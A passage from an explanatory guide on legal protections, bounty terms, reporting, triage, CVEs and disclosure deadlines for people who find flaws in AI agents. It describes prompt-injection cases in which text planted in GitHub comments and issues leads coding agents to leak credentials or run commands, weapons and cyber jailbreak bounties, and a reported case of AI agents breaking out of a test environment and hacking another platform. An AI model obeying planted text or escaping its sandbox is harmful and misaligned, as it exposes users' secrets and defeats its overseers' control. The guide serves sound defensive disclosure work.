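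A finder who tests with an AI agent should expect to answer for what it does. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, held that under the 1986 statute the one who accesses a computer is a person, not the agent. According to the technology-law blog Techdirt, it is difficult to work out which person. The question had become practical that summer, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic then admitted that its own models had done something similar. The person who launched the agent is an obvious candidate, so a careful finder confines a testing agent to the accounts under test and watches it while it runs.

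Copyright law adds another risk, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and one of them covers good-faith security research. That exemption applies to devices the finder has lawfully acquired, but research on someone else's system requires the owner's authorization. The exemption therefore gives little protection to a finder who tests a hosted service without permission.

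In October 2024, the Librarian refused a separate exemption for research on bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that an exemption would not help, because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. That reasoning suggests that much ordinary prompting doesn't violate section 1201, but a finder can't treat it as a guarantee. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

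For many finders, losing an account is probably a more immediate danger than going to court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) reports that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. The Justice Department's policy doesn't prevent this, because a company can close an account without involving a prosecutor. A suspended finder also can't check whether the vendor has fixed the flaw.

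### Britain and the European Union

Finders in Britain have even less to rely on, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains no defense for good-faith research. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher who accessed a criminal's network during an investigation and raised concerns with a senior police officer. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would take the public interest into account. Researchers and industry groups replied that nobody can build a business or buy professional insurance on that kind of assurance.

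On December 9, 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action* (2026) announced that the government would create a statutory defense letting cybersecurity companies probe other organizations' systems without risking prosecution. The announcement mentions companies, so it is unclear whether the defense would cover independent finders. Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* reported that the plan did not specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply. KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) noted that the government had still not published the National Security Bill, which is supposed to include the defense. Until Parliament passes the bill, the 1990 Act applies as before.

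In May, people whom officials had briefed on the proposals told The Record that the defense would be very narrow. It would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and only by British nationals with an accreditation that about 300 people held. They would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability.

Such a defense would be nearly useless for testing AI agents, because planting hostile text in a document is not scanning. A finder who must stop at the first success also can't measure how often the attack works, so a vendor with a threshold like OpenAI's could reject the report. The proposals required accredited people to conduct tests personally and did not address whether work by an AI tool would count. The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposals, so the bill may be broader.

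In the EU, protection depends on the country. A spokesperson for CyberUp, a British campaign to reform the 1990 Act, told Martin that Malta, Portugal and Belgium had already modernized their laws to protect ethical researchers. British industry figures also count Germany among the countries with less restrictive rules, but *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Germany's computing society, calls for changes to the law to protect finders. It discusses trade-secret and copyright law as well as the criminal code, so reforming the criminal law alone may not settle a finder's legal position. Since the finder, the vendor and the servers may be in different countries, one test can fall under several sets of laws.

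### What a safe harbor covers

A vendor can remove much of this uncertainty by giving finders permission, because their access is then authorized. GitHub, for example, treats research that follows its bounty policy as authorized under the computer-fraud and copyright statutes. It also grants a limited exemption from site policies that the research would otherwise violate.

In 2024, after a review of seven leading AI developers, summarized by Stanford HAI, a group of researchers asked AI companies for similar promises. They wanted a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions. They considered companies' own access programs a poor substitute, partly because the programs are not independent of the companies. According to CyberScoop, for example, OpenAI vets applicants to its network of outside testers, commissions the work and decides who does it, and some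 members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

HackerOne (2026) published standard terms for AI research in January. A company that adopts them promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and take no legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and agrees to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The standard terms cover testing specific to AI systems, such as probing for unintended outputs and ways around safety measures, so they include some research that the Justice Department's policy may leave out.

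HackerOne also says that a company should not decide by itself whether research was in good faith, and may not withdraw its protection retroactively. New programs include HackerOne's older safe harbor for conventional security research by default, but a company has to opt in to the AI terms. It can adopt either one without the other, so a finder whose test involves both a model's behavior and ordinary code should look for both. A badge on the program's page shows which ones apply.

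This protection covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If an agent combines several companies' products, the finder may need permission from each company. The adopting company can support the finder if another company brings a claim, but it can't prevent the claim. It also can't bind prosecutors, although its authorization would make a charge of unauthorized access harder to sustain.

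HackerOne's announcement also contains no explicit promise to keep accounts open, a promise the researchers had requested in 2024. An exemption from the terms of service may have that effect, but it would be wise to ask. Adopting the terms does not change a program's scope, so a company might promise not to sue over a jailbreak and still decline to handle the report. HackerOne advises finders to clarify borderline cases before testing, and a written answer belongs in the log.

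The Justice Department's definition of good faith requires the finder to avoid harm to individuals and the public. IBM (2025) uses nearly the same definition but also requires the finder to avoid harming IBM. A test that disrupted the company's systems without affecting any customer might therefore fall outside its safe harbor, and a vendor using this wording would have more room to dispute a finder's good faith.

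Many vendors make no promise, including those that Piao and colleagues found to have no channel for reports. The finder can then ask for written permission, or report anonymously and accept the risk. Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 systems they surveyed accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's HackerOne form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. Anonymity offers limited protection to a finder who plans to publish under their own name, since the vendor will then learn who they are.

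### Bounties that require silence

Permission to test does not always include permission to publish. Nine of the systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow public disclosure, including Google's AI rewards program and the security programs that Anthropic and OpenAI run on bounty platforms, but there may still be conditions. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks finders not to reveal a flaw to the public or a third party without notice from the company, though Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. A finder who suspects that a rival's product has the same flaw should ask Anthropic whether they may warn the rival.

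The strictest terms apply to jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer bounties for these, but only to people who have signed a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's still applies after the company fixes the problem. Anthropic also grades each submission against criteria that the finder can't see.

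Anthropic handles jailbreaks for cyberattacks very differently. It recently set up a separate program for those that affect its Fable 5 model, after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model within days of its launch because of its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account of the two kinds of program gives this comparison:

| | Weapons bounties (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Cyber jailbreak program (Anthropic) |
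|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Applicants whom the company accepts | Anyone |
| Nondisclosure agreement | Required | None |
| Publication | Only with the company's express consent | Allowed once the finder has coordinated the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other affected vendors | Unclear | Allowed |
| Payment | Yes | No |

The case for confidentiality is that criminals or terrorists could use a jailbreak before the company blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave take this danger seriously, citing reports that the militant group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks.

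Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the confidentiality agreements cover too much and last too long. Under the older norms of coordinated disclosure, a finder accepted an embargo of a few months and could still warn other affected parties privately. The agreements have no such limits, so a finder who has signed one may be unable to tell a government about the danger or warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want exceptions for both kinds of warning.

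The companies' argument for secrecy is much stronger for weapon-making instructions, and the prompts that produce them, than for other information. The instructions remain dangerous after the company blocks the prompt, and the prompt may still work on a competitor's model, so long-lasting secrecy makes sense for both. But neither danger is a reason to stop a finder from revealing, after a fix, that a jailbreak existed and how long the company took to block it.

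Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because it came under outside pressure, not because the risk is smaller. The timing supports them, but Anthropic could have another reason. Defenders can often patch software that a jailbroken model helps someone attack, but they have no equally quick remedy for a biological weapon. The cyber program is better evidence that an AI company can accept jailbreak reports from anyone without demanding a nondisclosure agreement, at least when it isn't paying for them.

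Anthropic has argued for paying testers because, without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone who finds a jailbreak may sell it on the black market. A nondisclosure agreement can work against that aim by driving away skilled testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought that signing a nondisclosure agreement was "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign one to tell a company about its own problems, especially when they might not get paid. These few comments can't show how many testers stay away, but they suggest that the agreements harm the companies as well.

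A finder who wants to publish should read a program's terms before submitting anything to it. Someone who has made an agent leak data can usually report it through a security program that allows publication. Someone who has found a weapons jailbreak has much less choice, because posting it openly would be dangerous and the bounties for such jailbreaks require confidentiality. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people they knew at the companies to get their findings noticed, and most finders have no such contacts.

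## Sending the report and handling it

Longpre and colleagues found that many experienced AI researchers were unaware of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and were even less familiar with coordinators such as CERT/CC. Some developers have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. Someone who finds a flaw in an agent may also have to choose which of several companies to report it to.

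### Finding who can fix the flaw

Four kinds of organization may be able to prevent the harm:

| Organization | What it can change | A sign that it should get the report |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How readily the model obeys planted text | The attack works in several unrelated products that use the model |
| Product vendor | Which tools the agent has, and when it asks for approval | Removing one of the agent's permissions stops the harm |
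| Tool maintainer | What the connector or MCP server accepts and returns | The tool misbehaves with other agents too |
| Deploying business | Its own accounts, keys and settings | A fresh installation with the recommended settings is safe |

The finder can check these signs by changing one part of the setup at a time. Swapping the model is the least informative change, because another model may just happen to resist that wording. Removing a permission is more useful, because if the harm stops, whoever granted the permission can fix the problem. When the tests don't settle the question, the product vendor is usually the best first contact, since it chose both the model and the tools.

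The best-known company may be the wrong one to contact. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that the firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. The firm reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems, despite the headline, and some of the affected software came from Amazon Web Services. By late November 2026, the five flaws the firm had identified publicly had been fixed, but many of those it had reported privately had not. A report sent only to Anthropic would not have reached the people who maintain the affected software.

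A finder also can't rely on one company to tell the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even those whose models could plausibly have the same weakness. The finder therefore has to write to each company and should tell each one who else knows, so that they can agree on a publication date.

CERT/CC can take over much of this work. A finder should consider involving it when a flaw affects several vendors, when a vendor doesn't answer, or when two companies each insist the other is responsible. It is less useful when a single responsive vendor can fix the flaw, because every additional recipient might leak the details. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, so a finder who has promised a vendor a longer embargo should mention that in the request.

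### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI because existing reporting forms differ so much. They compared 12 reporting systems and found that OpenAI's security form on the platform Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Someone who found a flaw affecting three companies might have to describe it three times, using different terms each time.

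FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next, so someone reporting a harmless malfunction doesn't have to describe an attacker. Depending on the case, the report has 17 to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory. The optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how often it occurs, and session identifiers that let a developer find the conversation in its own logs.

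The finder can then download the report without sending it to anyone, and by default FLARE-AI's server keeps no copy. If the finder names a particular model as the affected system, the software suggests its developer as a recipient, along with suitable coordinators and databases. It sends the report in a machine-readable format to the recipients the finder selects, and can convert it into CERT/CC's format. The software is designed to give developers the full technical details but incident databases only public information, which matters while the flaw is under embargo.

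There is little evidence so far that FLARE-AI works. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations between June and August 2025, and security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. After these sessions, the team fixed confusing terms, added missing "unknown" options, and changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original seemed to make finders admit wrongdoing. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, but lists this as future work. It also acknowledges that people could abuse the automatic distribution. Good reports become more useful when they reach dozens of organizations at once, but bad reports sent this way also do more harm.

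### What a report on an agent needs

An agent's behavior depends on its model, its tools and chance, so the report has to describe all three. It should include:

- what the victim loses, in the first sentence, and what the attacker needs to begin, such as the ability to send the victim an email;
- the product, version, model and means of access recorded in the test log, plus the mode the model was in;
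- the date, time and time zone of each test;
- every tool connected to the agent, what it could read, change or send, and any approval it requested;
- the settings that differed from the defaults;
- the planted text and the steps, in a separate and clearly labeled file;
- the number of attempts and successes, and what counted as a success;
- a change that would prevent the harm, if the finder can name one;
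- who else has the report, any sign that attackers already use the flaw, and when the finder intends to publish.

Putting the attack in a separate file protects the vendor as well as its users, because a vendor that sorts incoming reports with an AI agent could otherwise feed the attack to that agent. Publication plans belong in the report because organizations that receive such reports told Longpre and colleagues that this information was critical for setting priorities. Of the 12 existing reporting systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's had forms that asked for it.

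The success rate needs some care. Suppose an agent sends a test document to the attacker's account in 7 of 20 runs. The observed rate is 35 percent, but 20 runs are too few to establish the true rate precisely. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.35), n is the number of runs (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result is 0.374 ± 0.193, or about 18 to 57 percent. If many finders ran such experiments and calculated their intervals this way, roughly 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true rate.

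This matters for a program with a threshold like OpenAI's 50 percent. The observed rate is below the threshold, but the interval includes 50 percent, so the attack's true success rate may still qualify. With 70 successes in 200 runs, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would shrink to about 29 to 42 percent, and the finder could be fairly confident that the attack missed the threshold.

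The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and under the same conditions, so each run should start in a fresh session. An agent with memory of the last attempt may behave differently. If the finder tried several wordings, the report should give the results for each, not just for the most successful one.

### Acknowledging, reproducing and rating

The vendor's first task is to tell the finder that a person has read the report and when to expect an answer. An automatic receipt does neither, so a finder who hears nothing else can't tell whether the investigation is slow or the email was lost.

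The vendor should then recreate the finder's setup, including the permissions, and run the attack often enough to have a fair chance of reproducing it. The vendor can use the finder's interval to decide how many runs to plan. If the true success rate is at the low end, 18 percent, fifteen runs will all fail only about 5 percent of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). If the attack still fails, the vendor should look for the finder's original session in its logs before closing the report, because the product may have changed since then.

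Vendors commonly rate severity with CVSS, which scores flaws from 0 to 10 based largely on what an attacker could gain and how easily. A modest success rate shouldn't lower the score much if an attacker can retry freely. The score also shouldn't depend on whether the vendor knows how to fix the flaw. If vendors rated flaws as minor because they couldn't fix them, customers would hear less about the risks likely to last longest.

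### CVEs for hosted services

The CVE Program authorizes organizations called numbering authorities to assign CVE identifiers, each within a defined scope. A vendor that is the authority for its own products decides first whether a flaw in them gets an identifier. If it declines, the finder can ask another authority with a suitable scope or the program's authority of last resort.

For a time, only the provider of a cloud service could assign or request a CVE identifier for a flaw in it. The CVE Program's current rules, *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*, no longer contain that restriction. They treat deciding whether something is a vulnerability as separate from deciding whether to assign an identifier, and a numbering authority may not refuse to assign one solely because the product is a cloud service or uses AI. When only the vendor can act on the flaw, the record carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service".

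Large vendors have begun to follow this approach. Microsoft (2024) decided to issue CVEs for significant cloud flaws that customers don't need to act on, and added a filter to hide them. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*, Google Cloud does the same, but only for critical flaws.

A CVE identifier can be useful even when customers have nothing to install, because they may still have work to do after the vendor repairs the service. If an attacker could have copied their access keys, fixing the flaw doesn't stop the attacker from using the copies. Customers have to replace the keys and check for misuse, and they will only know to do this if the vendor warns them. A CVE is most useful for this when it comes with an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, the dates of exposure and what users should do.

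It is less clear when a prompt injection deserves an identifier. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) questioned whether the CVE program was ready to capture AI-related flaws adequately. CVE Board minutes mention a draft playbook from the program's AI working group, which emphasized that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. That view suggests assigning an identifier to the fixable part, such as an agent's unrestricted ability to send files. Assigning one to every wording that triggers the problem would fill the list with near-duplicates.

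### What EU law has required since September

Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available.

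A finder's private report doesn't by itself start the vendor's reporting deadline. In *CRA Reporting*, Brombach (2026) quotes the Act's definition of active exploitation, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in someone's system without the owner's permission. A demonstration between the finder's own accounts doesn't meet that definition. If the finder has seen evidence of real attacks, it should go near the top of the report, because the vendor may then have only 24 hours to send its first warning.

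ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that the notification goes to the agency and to national incident response teams, through a platform with measures to protect confidentiality. Brombach is therefore also wrong to describe the obligation as a duty to publish a report. The Act separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users, and notifying the authorities does not fulfil that duty. Neither step automatically produces a CVE.

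The new platform is also of little direct use to finders. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that it would not accept voluntary reports of vulnerabilities and near misses until a later phase. Organizations that support open-source projects, which the Act calls stewards, do not have to report until December 2027. That delay could matter for MCP tools, many of which are open source.

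The Act may not cover all AI agents. It applies to "products with digital elements", a phrase that fits installed coding agents and browsers. An agent used only through a website is harder to classify, and the Commission's reporting guidance doesn't address the question. Its vendor needs legal advice before assuming that the 24-hour rule doesn't apply.

### Bounties without a warning

Security researcher Aonan Guan's reports to three large vendors show how a flaw can go through triage without users hearing of it. Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that outsiders could hijack AI agents that run on GitHub Actions, a service for automating work on code. The agents read proposed code changes and comments, which outsiders can often write. Text planted there could make the agents reveal the project's keys and access tokens. Guan called the attack "Comment and Control".

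The attack worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan reported it to Anthropic first, in October 2025. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Anthropic asked whether the attack could steal more sensitive data, and Guan showed that it could. In November, the company raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100. GitHub first called the Copilot flaw a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid $1,337.

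The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the three companies had assigned a CVE or published an advisory by the time Guan went public in April. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly still running a vulnerable version and might never find out. The companies didn't respond to Lyons's questions.

Anthropic's $100 payment looks very small for the severity rating it gave the report. But the company's bounty rules, posted six months later, offer the same amount for a report on a design choice that leads Anthropic to document a risk. Anthropic had done so here, adding a warning that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted code changes. The company seems to have scored the report as a critical vulnerability but handled it as a gap in the documentation.

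The vendors had some reason not to announce a fix, since calling the flaw fixed would have given users the false confidence that Bargury warns about. GitHub classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. Guan said in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that Google had added protective instructions to its agent's prompt, while Anthropic had blocked one of the tools its agent could use. He thought neither change removed the underlying weakness, although he hadn't attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's.

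A vendor can state in an advisory that a risk remains, as Anthropic did in its documentation. The documentation mainly reaches people setting up the tool. Someone who installed it months earlier has little reason to read the page again, and a vulnerability scanner won't check it. The case for a CVE was strongest for the Anthropic and Google tools, because users could stay on old versions of them. Copilot's agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, so its users had no old version to replace, though they might still have needed to replace their keys.

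A few months later, Anthropic did assign a CVE to a related flaw. The security firm Novee showed at the Black Hat conference that a hostile issue report on GitHub could lead Claude Code to run an attacker's commands and expose credentials. According to Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, Anthropic released several patches before assigning CVE-2026-54316. Google gave the flaw Novee found in Gemini CLI the maximum score of 10 and changed which inputs the program trusts when it runs unattended. OpenAI secured its own repository and documented that a file its Codex agent reads could contain hostile instructions. Anthropic could evidently describe the Claude Code flaw in a CVE record even though the attack began with planted text.

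### Lovable's closed reports

The reports that Lovable mishandled in 2026 concerned a simpler flaw, with no prompt injection. Customers build apps on its service by chatting with an AI, and until 2025 anyone could read the chats and source code of projects marked "public". Many customers had thought the word applied only to their finished app, so Lovable gradually closed that access. On February 3, 2026, a change to its systems accidentally reopened it. (The company's 2025 dispute with a rival's employee was about data in apps that customers had built.)

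The first report arrived through HackerOne on February 22. Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) explains that HackerOne's triagers closed it and several later reports without passing them on, because the documents Lovable had given them still described the access as intended. On April 20, a researcher described the flaw publicly. Lovable first denied that it had suffered a data breach, then repaired the flaw within two hours. Because the repair was so quick, engineering difficulty can't explain the 57-day delay after the first report.

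The researcher who went public, known as @weezerOSINT, wrote in posts quoted by The Stack that Lovable had marked a report of March 3 as triaged, then protected new projects while leaving older ones exposed. This is hard to reconcile with Lovable's statement that every report was closed without reaching its security team. The researcher had tested two projects belonging to the same developer, and the service refused access to the newer one but returned the older one's source code. Whatever happened to the March report, this difference is good evidence that the access was unintended. A finder who expects a vendor to answer "this is by design" should look for a similar inconsistency and include it in the report.

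Lovable accepted responsibility for the outdated documents and thanked the researchers. It said it would retrain the triagers, re-examine all earlier reports, and update the triage instructions whenever a product change affects access to user data. The last measure addresses the cause most directly, because outside triagers can only judge reports against the product description they have.

The Stack also reports that HackerOne closed later reports as duplicates. This is normal when a program pays only the first finder. But if duplicates show that several people found the same hole independently, an attacker can probably find it too, and the vendor should reconsider any decision to leave it open.

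### Too many reports

Vendors and maintainers also have far more reports to sort than they used to. Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, described on a mailing list "a seemingly unending deluge" from people using language models to search for flaws. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could rediscover a flaw found this way, and to stop keeping such reports private. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied on the list that some flaws can be found with a small model on a desktop computer, while others take tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. He also argued that dropping the embargo wouldn't reduce the work, because maintainers would have to interrupt other repairs to respond to each publication.

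Counts of published vulnerabilities support the complaint indirectly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, who found an average of 174 new CVEs a day in 2026, up from 132 in 2025. He forecast 70,135 for the whole year, a rise of 46 percent. These counts cover all kinds of software and leave out the invalid and duplicate reports that someone also had to read. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) report that participants, about half of whom receive and validate reports, described sharply increased workloads.

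Vulnerabilities are being found faster than they are fixed. By late November, Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). This doesn't show that maintainers ignored the rest, because some may be recent or may have patches that Anthropic hasn't confirmed. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that finding vulnerabilities had become easier than ever, but that the resulting reduction in risk was not yet sufficient.

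Reports about agents are especially time-consuming to check. A maintainer can sometimes confirm an ordinary bug by reading a few lines of code, but confirming an unreliable prompt injection may take 15 runs in a carefully recreated setup. This makes it tempting to close a report after one failed attempt, or to rely on a list of known behaviors, as HackerOne's triagers did. The pressure makes such mistakes understandable, but it is a weaker excuse for Lovable, because several people had correctly reported the same flaw and the error was in the company's own instructions.

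Finders who use AI can reduce the burden by checking their results before sending them. In its guidance for AI-assisted research, the CVE Program asks them to work out whether a flaw is likely to matter in real installations, and to answer a supplier's reasonable questions about alternative fixes. It advises against assigning an identifier when the flaw affects only a setup that the supplier doesn't support or that has no real security relevance. Finders should also combine findings that have the same cause. For example, ten wordings that exploit one missing restriction belong in one report, with a success rate for each.

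Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends model-written reports that no person has checked directly to open-source projects, but only if they have signed up (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers who sign up get the findings sooner but have more checking to do, while other projects don't have to deal with unreviewed reports from the scanner.

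## Setting a deadline and checking the fix

After a vendor accepts a report, the finder has to decide how long to keep the flaw private. Waiting for the vendor to say it has finished the fix can take months (seven in one case at Cursor), so a careful finder names a publication date in the first message.

### Choosing and announcing the date

The two most familiar default deadlines are CERT/CC's 45 days and Google Project Zero's 90, and the difference matters to many vendors. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page tracks the flaws the team reported in 2026. By November 3, vendors had fixed 57 of them: 29 within 45 days, 25 more by day 90, and three after that. Six others were overdue and still open, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

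At the same pace, 21 of the 57 fixes would have missed Project Zero's coming 60-day limit, and 38 would have missed the 30-day limit that follows it. Vendors may speed up, though. Fifteen of the fixes arrived between days 70 and 90, which suggests some vendors plan their work around the deadline.

All of these flaws were in conventional software, such as image decoders and operating systems. A company that runs its own agent can usually deploy a fix sooner, so 45 days is a reasonable starting point for a hosted service. Ninety days makes more sense when other companies have to build the fix into their own products.

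The announcement should give a calendar date, what the finder intends to publish, and what would change the date. A short extension is reasonable if the vendor commits to a release. The security firm modzero's *Disclosure Policy* gives a developer 14 more days if the developer promises to ship the fix in that time. If the vendor never answers, modzero publishes 14 days after its first message. A finder with an unanswered report about an agent should try CERT/CC before publishing, because the message may have gone to the wrong company.

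Long extensions should be rare. Project Zero counts 10 among 2,103 cases, including one of 216 days for the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown. An extension that lasts "until the repair is ready" removes the deadline.

Signs of real attacks are a reason to shorten the embargo. To help users protect themselves, Google supports publishing a flaw after seven days if attackers are exploiting it and the vendor has released neither a patch nor an advisory. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the vendor can get three extra days, and if it releases a patch in that time, the technical details stay private until day 37. Only the vendor has the logs of a hosted agent, so the finder should ask the vendor to search them for earlier attacks and report the result.

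### Who has to act on the fix

When a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, the finder can publish once a retest shows that the fix works and customers have had time to replace any keys the flaw exposed. Project Zero's policy allows the finder and vendor to agree to publish before the deadline, and the finder of a flaw in a hosted agent should propose this at the start.

A fix takes longer to protect users when they have to install it themselves. In 2020, Project Zero published on day 90 no matter when the vendor released a patch, so a patch released on day 89 left users one day to install it. Willis (2021) announced the current policy, under which Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details if the vendor releases a patch within 90 days. This policy suits coding agents, AI browsers and MCP servers that run on users' own machines.

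Agent products may also depend on another company's fix. Willis (2025) calls the delay between a supplier's fix and its appearance in the products built on it the "upstream patch gap". To shorten this delay, Project Zero began announcing flaws within about a week of reporting them, naming the vendor and product but giving no technical details. Willis concedes that this may bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose flaws nobody else can fix. That describes most vendors of hosted agents, so a finder has less reason to announce their flaws this way.

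If the vendor can reduce a weakness but not eliminate it, the deadline should apply to a change the vendor can finish, such as making the agent ask before it sends a file. The finder then publishes on the agreed date, even if the model still sometimes obeys planted text. Extending the embargo would do little for users, because other people keep finding ways to exploit the same weakness. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July, all through the same flaw.

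Vendors that share a flaw rarely finish fixing it at the same time. For one group of shared flaws, Lin, Hassan and Adams found that fixes came out a median of four days after disclosure, and that the median gap between the first and last patch ranged from 35 days to more than a year. If the finder waits for everyone, the slowest vendor sets the publication date. It is better to write to all the vendors on the same day, give them one deadline, and ask those who finish early not to describe the flaw until then. A hosted service can easily keep the flaw secret after fixing it, but an open-source project usually can't, because anyone can read the changed code.

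Vendors also affect how quickly others patch. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found that competition influenced how long a company took to patch a shared flaw, as did companies in other markets with the same flaw.

### Why a deadline changes the vendor's choice

A vendor pays for a repair, but its users suffer most of the harm from a delay. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled what happens when a body such as CERT/CC sets a publication date, T, and the vendor then chooses a repair date, τ. In simplified form, the vendor tries to minimize

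C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

Here C is the cost of the repair, which is higher if the vendor has to rush. L is the loss that attacks cause, and λ is the share of that loss the vendor bears, for example through lost customers. The cost to society is C + L. If λ is less than 1, the vendor ignores part of the harm and repairs the flaw later than would be best for society. Publication makes L grow faster, so each further day of delay costs the vendor more.

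An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that repairing a hosted agent by day τ costs $1.6 million divided by τ. Until the vendor repairs the flaw, attacks cause losses of $1,000 a day while it is private and $16,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears one-ninth of these losses.

| Deadline | Day of repair | Cost of repair | Loss from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
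| None | 120 | $13,000 | $120,000 | $133,000 |
| 90 days | 90 | $18,000 | $90,000 | $108,000 |
| 40 days | 40 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| 20 days | 30 | $53,000 | $180,000 | $233,000 |

With a 40-day deadline, the vendor finishes just in time, because missing it would raise the vendor's own share of the losses from about $111 to $1,778 a day. A 20-day deadline is worse than none, because rushing costs so much that the vendor chooses to finish ten days late, and attackers can use the published flaw during those ten days.

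Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a shorter embargo is generally justified when users can protect themselves without a patch. Customers who can disconnect an agent from their mail are in a similar position, if the publication tells them what to disconnect.

The model also implies that a deadline works only if the vendor expects the finder to keep to it. Project Zero credits consistent enforcement with getting one vendor to respond 40 percent faster over seven years and another to release security updates twice as regularly.

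### Whether publication speeds up repairs

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that publishing an unpatched flaw raised its chance of getting a patch on a given day by 137 percent, and that publishing immediately would bring the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), reports essentially the same effect, an increase of nearly two and a half times.

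They also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, and that vendors responded faster when CERT/CC had handled the flaw. They suggest that CERT/CC's analysis and its contacts at the vendors may explain the faster response. If so, a coordinator may speed up a repair even if nobody publishes the flaw.

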